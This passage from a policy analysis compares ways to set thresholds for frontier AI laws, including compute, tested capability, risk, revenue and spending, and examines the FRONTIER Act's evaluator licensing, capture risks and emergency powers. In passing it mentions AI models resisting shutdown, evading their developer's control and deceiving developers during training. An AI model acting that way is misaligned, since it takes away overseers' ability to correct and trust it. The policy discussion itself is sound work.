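Over time, a fixed threshold can cover too many models while also missing dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler report that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold that covers only the leading model today will, in 20 months, also cover models trained with a tenth of the new leader's compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26.

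Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how they can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it. This growing efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, even though the growing number of covered models is a reason to raise it.

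People can also disagree about which computation to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the main training run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 1 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. SB 53 also counts the reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25. The EU counts the artificial data too, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. Only the EU's method would put this model above a threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler thought the difference hardly mattered because training after the main run usually added about 1 percent, but Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates of 10 to 20 percent for newer reasoning models.

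Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to cover a set share of each year's models, and would combine several measures in a risk index. An adjusting threshold would keep up with the frontier, but a developer couldn't tell before training whether its model would exceed it.

### Tested capability and estimated risk

A capability threshold, like the trigger in an if-then commitment, is closer to what people fear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such thresholds in their safety frameworks by 2024, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to define their own. California therefore uses compute and revenue to determine which companies have the main duties, and leaves much of the content of those duties to each company's own framework.

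The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to behavior such as resisting shutdown and to abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, weapons or automated AI research. Developers of covered models would have to report such findings within seven days, including near misses in which only luck prevented harm.

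Ball and Ramakrishnan see a perverse incentive in any law that applies only once a model turns out to be dangerous, because a developer could avoid the law by not looking for dangers. The bill partly addresses this by barring anyone from using a developer's report as evidence against the developer in court, and barring governments from using the report to regulate the developer. But a developer that runs few tests would still give Commerce less reason to cover its model.

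Capability isn't the same as risk, either. A model might be able to help a terrorist when no terrorist has access to it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. As in cost-benefit analysis, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected harm = *P* × *S*,

where *P* is the probability of the harm in a year and *S* is its size. For marginal risk, *P* is the increase in probability that the model causes. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people by 0.01 percentage points. The expected harm is 0.0001 × 10,000, or one extra death a year.

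A risk threshold is the level above which a risk is considered too high. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Many regulators in other industries limit each person's yearly risk of death to one in a million. One extra death a year in a country of 340 million people is far below that limit.

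But regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The attack in the example would kill 10,000 people, and the model adds at least 100 times the permitted probability. The model therefore fails this kind of limit, even though it easily passes the other kind.

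Nobody could apply the stricter limit directly to an AI model today. If the limit were one in a million and ten groups a year tried to build the weapon, the model could raise each group's chance of success by no more than one in ten million. The biology trial could have missed an effect far larger than that. A developer facing such a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, which would be hard to disprove with so little data.

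Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a capability could lead to harm and work out how capable a model could be before the risk exceeded that level. In practice, it would test for that level of capability. They think developers have mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and neglected how likely that is, which can make a capability threshold too strict.

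### Why 50 people or $1 billion?

Thresholds based on the size of harm determine which dangers a developer has to plan for. In SB 53, the harm has to come from a single incident.

The legislature gave no reason for the thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion in the findings at the start of the law. It mentioned AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and its wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill that required more than 100 victims. A later Assembly analysis puts the figure at 50, with the $1 billion unchanged. The amount per victim therefore doubled from $10 million to $20 million, so the thresholds seem to have been negotiated more than calculated.

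Many legal limits are somewhat arbitrary, and a legislature has to choose some number. The best argument for a limit near $1 billion in damage is probably that liability works badly for larger harms. A developer just large enough to have SB 53's main duties has about $500 million in annual revenue, so it couldn't pay for such a harm with a year's revenue.

The wording of a threshold matters as much as its numbers. SB 53 covers a risk that is "foreseeable and material", which roughly means that a careful developer could anticipate it and that it is large enough to matter. The law doesn't attach a probability to either word. The RAISE bill at one stage required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

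Suppose testers find a one-in-1,000 chance that a model will enable an attack that kills 10,000 people. The developer can now foresee this risk, and most people would call ten expected deaths material. But the attack isn't a probable consequence of releasing the model, and it isn't imminent, since nobody is about to carry it out.

SB 53 uses the word "imminent" only to shorten a reporting deadline. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Anthropic's draft bill instead used the word in a condition for stopping a model.

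To count as catastrophic under SB 53, a large harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If a hacker closely supervises a model while it shuts down a power grid, the attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

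Other serious harms fall below the threshold because no single incident has more than 50 victims. Examples are a cyberattack that kills 40 hospital patients and a chatbot that seriously harms thousands of users one at a time. SB 53 also excludes harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form, which brings the idea of marginal risk into the law. Ordinary law still applies to all of these cases, but a developer doesn't have to plan for them in its framework.

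### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI law to large developers and pay less attention to the properties of each model. Their sample text covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. They leave open how strict the duties should be.

Their main reason is that rules about individual models would miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a better training method. An employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. A hundred small models, each far below the compute threshold, might together do what one large model can.

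Some supporters of regulating AI developers as whole companies compare them to banks. American law often regulates financial companies as a whole because their products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can sensibly approve drugs one at a time because a drugmaker's later actions usually don't make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory.

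Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than training methods, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates. Such a threshold could still go out of date as AI budgets grow. Their sample definition is also partly vague because it covers research aimed at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company trying to avoid the law could argue that its research had a more modest aim.

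SB 53 combines the two approaches. It covers only developers above a compute threshold, and it places the main duties only on those that are also above a revenue threshold.

A new company's revenue and spending can differ enormously. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which it says is worth $32 billion and has about 320 words on its website. The FRONTIER Act includes a spending test for such companies.

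### Context of use

The EU AI Act also lists high-risk uses, with duties that don't depend on training compute. Heim and Koessler agree that risks such as discrimination in education, hiring and public services need rules of this kind, because the harm depends on what a school or an employer does with the system. Regulating by use is close to what Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047.

A law based on context can easily cover too much. Until March 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions had a "material impact" on access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a social media algorithm decides who sees a job advertisement. A business might therefore have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media.

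Regulating AI by use can also miss the worst dangers, because people who use AI to commit crimes won't file impact assessments. A list of regulated uses doesn't help with a model that deceives its developer during training, before anyone has used it.

### Three models

Three hypothetical general-purpose models show how much the choice of threshold matters. A company that has $20 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research trains the first model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This model translates and summarizes well but shows no dangerous capability in any test.

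A start-up with $5 million in revenue makes the second model by distilling a larger one that can plan serious cyberattacks. The distillation takes only 10^24 FLOP, and the small model keeps most of the larger one's ability. A company with $10 million in revenue that spends $2 billion a year on research makes the third model, which takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and can break into well-defended networks on its own.

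| Does this threshold catch the model? | Large but harmless | Small and distilled | Capable, from a company with little revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tested capability | No | Yes, if someone tests it | Yes |
| Possible harm above SB 53's line | No | Possibly | Probably |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No |
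| Spending above $1 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| High-risk use | Only in a listed use | Only in a listed use | Only in a listed use |

SB 53 would put the heaviest duties on the developer of the harmless model, because only that company exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds. This mistake would place little burden on the company, which would have to publish a framework and its risk assessments but could report that its tests had found nothing.

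The third developer would have much lighter duties despite its dangerous model. It would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it released the model, it would also have to publish basic facts such as the model's supported languages and intended uses. It wouldn't need a safety framework or have to summarize any risk assessment. If it used the model only internally, it wouldn't have to publish a report on it.

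SB 53 wouldn't apply to the distilled model. This is a weakness in Heim and Koessler's defense of compute as a first filter, because a model below the compute threshold never reaches the more accurate tests that follow. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in SB 53's findings, where they wrote that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need another law.

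The EU has a partial answer, since it can also classify a model by its capabilities, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models with a computing cost above $5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra. But at Heim and Koessler's prices, the start-up's 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000, so that rule would not have covered its model either.

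### Which thresholds favor incumbents?

New York's changes to the RAISE Act show that it can be hard to tell whom a threshold benefits. The original law counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amended law instead uses yearly revenue above $500 million. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

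Governor Hochul said she sought changes because the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the changes also followed pressure from the technology industry, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

The new definition of a large developer did little to help companies such as Google and OpenAI, which are above both thresholds. It exempted companies that had spent heavily but earned little so far, which are the incumbents' potential rivals. The lower penalties do help the incumbents, so a charge of regulatory capture would fit the penalties better than the definition. A critic would still have to show that the larger fines would have made the public safer.

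A high revenue threshold is therefore a poor way to keep newcomers out, but it can miss a dangerous start-up with rich investors. A spending threshold of $1 billion would cover such a start-up, which could easily afford to comply. A low compute threshold with no financial limit risks covering small start-ups too. When a developer modifies an existing model, SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run, so a start-up that adapts a very large open model might count as a frontier developer. The law's revenue threshold would still exempt that start-up from the main duties.

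If companies write capability thresholds and run the tests themselves, incumbents gain a different kind of influence. A developer could set the threshold just above what its next model can do, and few outsiders would know enough to object.

None of the financial thresholds would cover the start-up with the distilled model, and one low enough to do so would also cover thousands of harmless projects. It might be easier to put a duty on the developer of the model that the start-up copied. That developer could watch for customers who collect its model's answers in bulk, unless it had published the weights.

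## Can rules be designed to avoid both premature detail and capture?

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover later models trained largely on the outputs of the model it stopped. But it would bind only the original developer and people working with it, so a start-up that had copied the model independently could keep operating. The bill does more to address two general complaints about early rules, that they get technical details wrong and that incumbents shape them. It lets organizations choose and update the tests, and it puts the heaviest duties on the richest developers.

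In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. The sponsors then spent seven weeks narrowing the preemption and revising the audit rules. According to Capitol Releases, Bullock called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws.

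Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of his AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported, but neither seems to have happened by early December. Trahan published her outline in November and promised the full text of the rewritten bill later, according to Targeted News Service, so the July text is still the only complete version to judge. The rewrite would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models, Lau and colleagues report. They also count 56 Democratic seats in the next Senate, so a bill that needs 60 votes will need at least four Republicans. None of the three speakers at the December 1 panel that Keith covered predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

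### Tiers and exemptions

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers based on their total revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including their affiliates'. The totals are recalculated every month. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
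|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

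The tiers address the problem of fixed costs. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone. Because the totals cover three years, a developer can't avoid a tier just by moving some spending from December to January.

But a developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test, which leaves a large gap. The company in the earlier example has $10 million in yearly revenue, spends $2 billion a year on research, and has a model that can break into well-defended networks. Over three years it earns $30 million and spends $6 billion, so it would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no safety framework or auditor. So would a company with no sales that spent $20 billion. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test for large developers, since a company that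 can spend $1 billion on AI can pay an auditor.

A smaller problem is that the definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only companies that control each other through an intermediary. A subsidiary that a developer owns directly might not count. This looks like a drafting mistake, but a developer could use it to split its spending between two companies.

Tiers can also make evaluators more dependent on their clients. The June draft required licensed auditors for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill requires licensed evaluators only for the very large tier. This spares medium-sized companies a heavy cost, but it leaves evaluators with fewer possible clients. If there were only five, an evaluator that lost one would lose a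 fifth of its market.

### Who decides what to test?

An organization that wants a licence as an evaluator would have to propose benchmarks and methods, and explain how it will keep them up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve the plan, and would have to revoke the licence if technology made the methods obsolete. Congress wouldn't have to guess in 2027 which test will reveal a dangerous model in 2030, and an evaluator could replace a bad test much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

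This flexibility makes the standard vague, because evaluators would have to weigh a model's expected benefits against its remaining catastrophic risk. Suppose an evaluator values a model's benefits at $50 billion and fears a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the evaluator multiplied probability by damage, it could accept an almost 5 percent chance of disaster. The standard would allow more danger from more useful models, and the people in danger may not be the ones who benefit. Two honest evaluators could also reach opposite conclusions because they valued the benefits differently, and a developer could then hire the more generous one.

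Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA told the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from established standards bodies. His point is sound, but if companies write most of a standard, they gain the influence that critics of capture worry about. Congress could keep flexible methods and still set a maximum acceptable probability for the worst harms, regardless of a model's benefits. Nobody could measure that probability well today, but evaluators would at least have to state and defend their estimates.

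The bill's rules on access are stricter. Developers would have to give evaluators unredacted records on request, and evaluators would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. When METR reviewed Anthropic, the company could remove evidence before anyone else saw the report. Under the bill, a developer could redact the public copy, but officials could still read the original.

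The bill is less clear about what happens after a bad report. The developer would have two weeks to describe how it will make the recommended corrections, and the evaluator would then give its opinion on the plan. But the bill doesn't plainly require the developer to make them. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For a serious but less immediate danger, the main pressure on the developer would be bad publicity.

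### Who pays the evaluator?

Auditors who review large developers each year must not have a financial interest in them, and developers must not make payment depend on the result. Licensed evaluators would also have to disclose their funding and show their independence from the AI industry. These rules address bribes and shared investments, but they don't stop a developer from replacing a strict evaluator the following year.

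As a hypothetical example, suppose an unwelcome report gives an evaluator a 20 percent chance of losing a $15 million contract, an expected loss of $3 million. Softening the report carries a 1 percent chance that somebody discovers the problem and the evaluator loses a licence worth $100 million. That is an expected loss of $1 million, so the evaluator has a financial reason to soften the report. If the government checked enough reports to raise the chance of discovery to 5 percent, the expected loss from softening would rise to $5 million, and the evaluator would do better financially by reporting honestly.

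Two provisions in the bill could have this effect. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an evaluator's findings. An evaluator would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the evaluator had pointed out the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) arrives at a similar idea by using evolutionary game theory to study markets of private AI regulators. In its model, companies and regulators shift towards whatever behaviour is more profitable. If a government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour (a "bounty incentive"), companies learn to behave well when regulators are watching closely. The regulators then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in better methods, so unsafe behaviour becomes profitable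 again. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government rewards regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on losing a licence resembles the penalty in this scheme, but the bill has no similar reward because the developer pays the evaluator. The penalty also works only if someone eventually discovers the mistake. Someone may quickly find a software flaw that an evaluator missed, but an evaluator that underestimates the chance of a rare catastrophe may look competent for decades. The result is a warning about badly chosen payments, but it comes from a model rather than experience with real regulators, so it doesn't prove that the recommended payments would work.

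Liability would do little to correct this, because the bill makes licensed evaluators almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. If a careless evaluator missed a danger that led to $10 billion in damage but injured nobody, it would owe nothing. Without some protection, few organizations might take the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But a cap on damages would limit that risk while still holding careless evaluators liable.

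Public funding would address the conflict more directly. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an agency could assign each of them an evaluator, so they would no longer choose their own. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, and a larger fee could be collected the same way. Public money might also improve the government's own testing. The June draft would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office.

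An evaluator assigned by officials might have less reason to develop better methods, because good work wouldn't bring it new clients. It would also depend on those officials instead of on companies. An administration could assign the harshest evaluator to a company that criticized it, or a lenient one to a company it favored. Random assignment among qualified evaluators would make this harder, but there may not be enough of them.

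The bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, review the market every year by counting the licensed evaluators, looking for barriers to entry and judging the evaluators' independence from the industry. This is a sensible way to look for capture that develops slowly after a law has passed. But the first review is due within a year of enactment, when there may be no licensed evaluators to study, and the GAO can only recommend changes.

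### Disclosure first, with a power to stop

The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to register and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. No developer would need approval to release a model, and officials could not refuse a registration because they dislike the model. This avoids the delay and the barrier to entry that a licence could create. But the public may learn about a dangerous model only when its developer releases it, since the report on a new model can appear on the same day.

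The emergency power is meant for cases where disclosure fails, and it would cover training and internal use as well as release. If the risk was too urgent, the order could come without notice. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could expect a decision within 30 days of the request. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

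For a company whose model earns $100 million a month, a mistaken provisional order could cost $150 million in 45 days before any judge considered the evidence. A small company might not survive it. Anthropic's draft bill had the opposite weakness, because it made the government persuade a judge before an order could take effect. A compromise would let an order take effect immediately but guarantee a court hearing within a week or two, which seems a reasonable condition for a power this strong.

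The July bill also limits the executive branch. It would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. An administration could still try to evade this limit by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as a contract dispute or export controls.

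Another clause gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish assessment methods. Before making a finding of imminent risk, the Secretary must apply any relevant methods that the Secretary has published. If there are none, the Secretary doesn't need a technical assessment. Congress could require the Secretary to publish methods by a fixed date, with an exception for a danger that they don't cover.

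### Rules that can change

Detailed rules do less damage if somebody can correct them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, but would only allow the Under Secretary to raise them. Raising them would exempt harmless models as compute gets cheaper, but it wouldn't extend the rules to small, efficient ones, although the bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in efficiency.

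A threshold that can only rise also gives incumbents a reason to lobby for an increase every two years. If officials could lower it too, start-ups would have reason to worry about sudden new duties. Congress could allow changes in both directions and keep a spending test that protects small companies. The bill already delays any change for at least 180 days after the final rule appears and requires officials to publish their reasons after each review.

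Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, are a blunter way to address the fear that an early mistake will last. In the June draft, the audit and transparency duties and the broadest limits on state laws would have expired together after three years. The July bill has no sunset clause, so its narrower limits on state laws would also be permanent.

A three-year sunset leaves little time for a system that takes about two years to start. Suppose Congress passed the July bill in March 2027. The rules for licensing evaluators would be due around September. If the first licence took another six months, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire an evaluator. Evaluators would then have one year of guaranteed work before the law expired, so few would want to hire staff or build expensive tests. Opponents could also end the law just by blocking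 its renewal.

A sunset would work better if it ended the preemption after three years and left the safety duties in place. Companies that value one national rule would then have a reason to help Congress improve the law. But those companies couldn't plan on uniform rules beyond the third year.

Preemption also needs careful wording because it can remove rules without replacing them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would require incident reports only about frontier models, but would stop states from imposing new reporting duties on developers of any AI model. Read literally, the bill would stop a state from requiring the start-up with the small distilled model to report the theft of its weights, even though the bill itself would not require a report either. More general state laws, such as those on data breaches, could still apply.

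The word "new" is another likely source of lawsuits. It might spare laws that states had already passed, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists several existing laws, including Illinois's SB 315, as targets of the clause. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states similarly warned that technology companies would use the June draft's preemption in court to get state laws struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

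Trahan's proposed floor would protect the public if federal officials failed to enforce the law or incumbents weakened it, because a company would also have to win over the stricter states. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". For instance, a state might require faster incident reports but accept weaker audits. Comparing each duty separately would be easier than ranking whole laws.

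A floor also leaves companies with several sets of rules. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate is based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which are unrelated to catastrophic risk, so it is poor evidence of what a floor for frontier rules would cost.

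### Three ways to organize oversight

The FRONTIER Act combines private evaluators with a government agency. Other proposals rely more on private evaluators, on an agency, or on AI companies' own promises.

| | Government agency | Licensed private evaluators | Voluntary promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | Officials | Evaluators, with government approval | Companies |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Usually the companies they assess | Companies |
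| Main advantage | Can compel a company to act | Can change methods and hire specialists faster | Can start immediately |
| Main weakness | Slow, and open to political abuse | May compete to be lenient | Companies can abandon them |

Jack Clark and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019, before Clark helped found Anthropic. In their plan, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. This competition is useful if the government can measure the outcomes, but otherwise the regulators will compete mainly on price and convenience. That is a serious problem for rare disasters.

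Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies authorized by the government would certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. An early version of California's SB 813 similarly offered certified developers some protection in court. These plans give companies a reason to accept outside checks without forcing anyone to follow a standard that might be wrong.

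However, the reward removes some of the pressure that liability puts on a developer. If a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in claims over misuse and certification costs $20 million, it would gain $80 million by joining even if it became no safer, and the victims would lose the $100 million. Ball's exchange is worthwhile only if certification prevents more harm than the lost lawsuits would have. He could reply that courts handle such claims unpredictably and often too late, which is a fair criticism for very large harms. But a certificate from a lenient organization would still protect the public less than the courts do now. The FRONTIER Act mandates evaluations without offering such a reward, and the bill leaves states free to apply general injury law to developers.

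Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and promotes it across the country, supports the FRONTIER Act. It says it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. That removes one reason for suspicion, but Fathom still has an interest in its own idea succeeding.

The leaders of a conventional agency don't have to please paying clients, but they do have to please the president who appoints them. This year the White House opposed Utah's HB 286 and called it "unfixable", although the bill used the same compute threshold as the FRONTIER Act and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate. An administration that dislikes such duties could weaken the FRONTIER Act considerably without amending it. The duty to hire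 an evaluator starts only after the Under Secretary has licensed one that can take clients, so officials could delay the whole system by delaying the first licence. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which the government's own testers would have to do the evaluations.

Voluntary promises avoid that delay. The White House accord of September 2026 could give evaluators experience and show which audits are useful before Congress acts. But a developer that broke its promise would face no legal penalty under the accord. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that failed to follow its own published framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. Even that might cost a company less than delaying an important model, so the fine would probably have to grow with revenue to deter the largest developers.

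### Are these safeguards good enough?

The first practical difficulty is a possible shortage of evaluators. If six developers each needed a team of 30, the country would need 180 people who understand frontier models and are willing to work outside the companies that build them. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the best candidates have worked for a developer. Congress could let former employees serve if they sell their shares and stay off reviews of their old employer for several years.

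A shortage of evaluators helps in one way, because a developer can't easily replace a strict evaluator if the others are fully booked. But it also makes a bad evaluator hard for the government to remove. If only two organizations hold licences and one misses a dangerous capability, revoking its licence could leave half the industry without an evaluator. The bill relies heavily on the threat of revocation, which evaluators might then stop believing. A government team that could take over the work for a few months would help.

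Thomas Metcalf objects more broadly that the proposed remedies for regulatory capture in AI safety are inadequate. Much in the FRONTIER Act supports him. Its independence rules let developers choose their own evaluators, the officials who enforce those rules may themselves be captured, and the GAO can report problems but not fix them. Splitting power between several bodies makes capture more expensive, but the largest developers can afford to lobby all of them.

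Still, an inadequate safeguard can be better than none. Without the FRONTIER Act or a similar law, developers could keep choosing and paying outside reviewers and removing evidence from their reports, without having to show officials what they removed. The harm from capture also depends on the provision. If the rules on access and incident reports are captured, the public may learn too little, but probably no less than it would without them. A captured emergency power could be used to shut down an honest company, and captured preemption could remove state laws that work. Those two provisions therefore need the strictest limits.

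Nobody has yet shown that an evaluator can tell when a frontier model's remaining catastrophic risk is acceptable. Better pay and stricter independence rules would make evaluators' opinions more honest, but an honest evaluator with unreliable tests could still approve a dangerous model. Congress could treat the first few years of reports as a trial and compare different evaluators' conclusions about the same model before attaching heavier consequences to their opinions.
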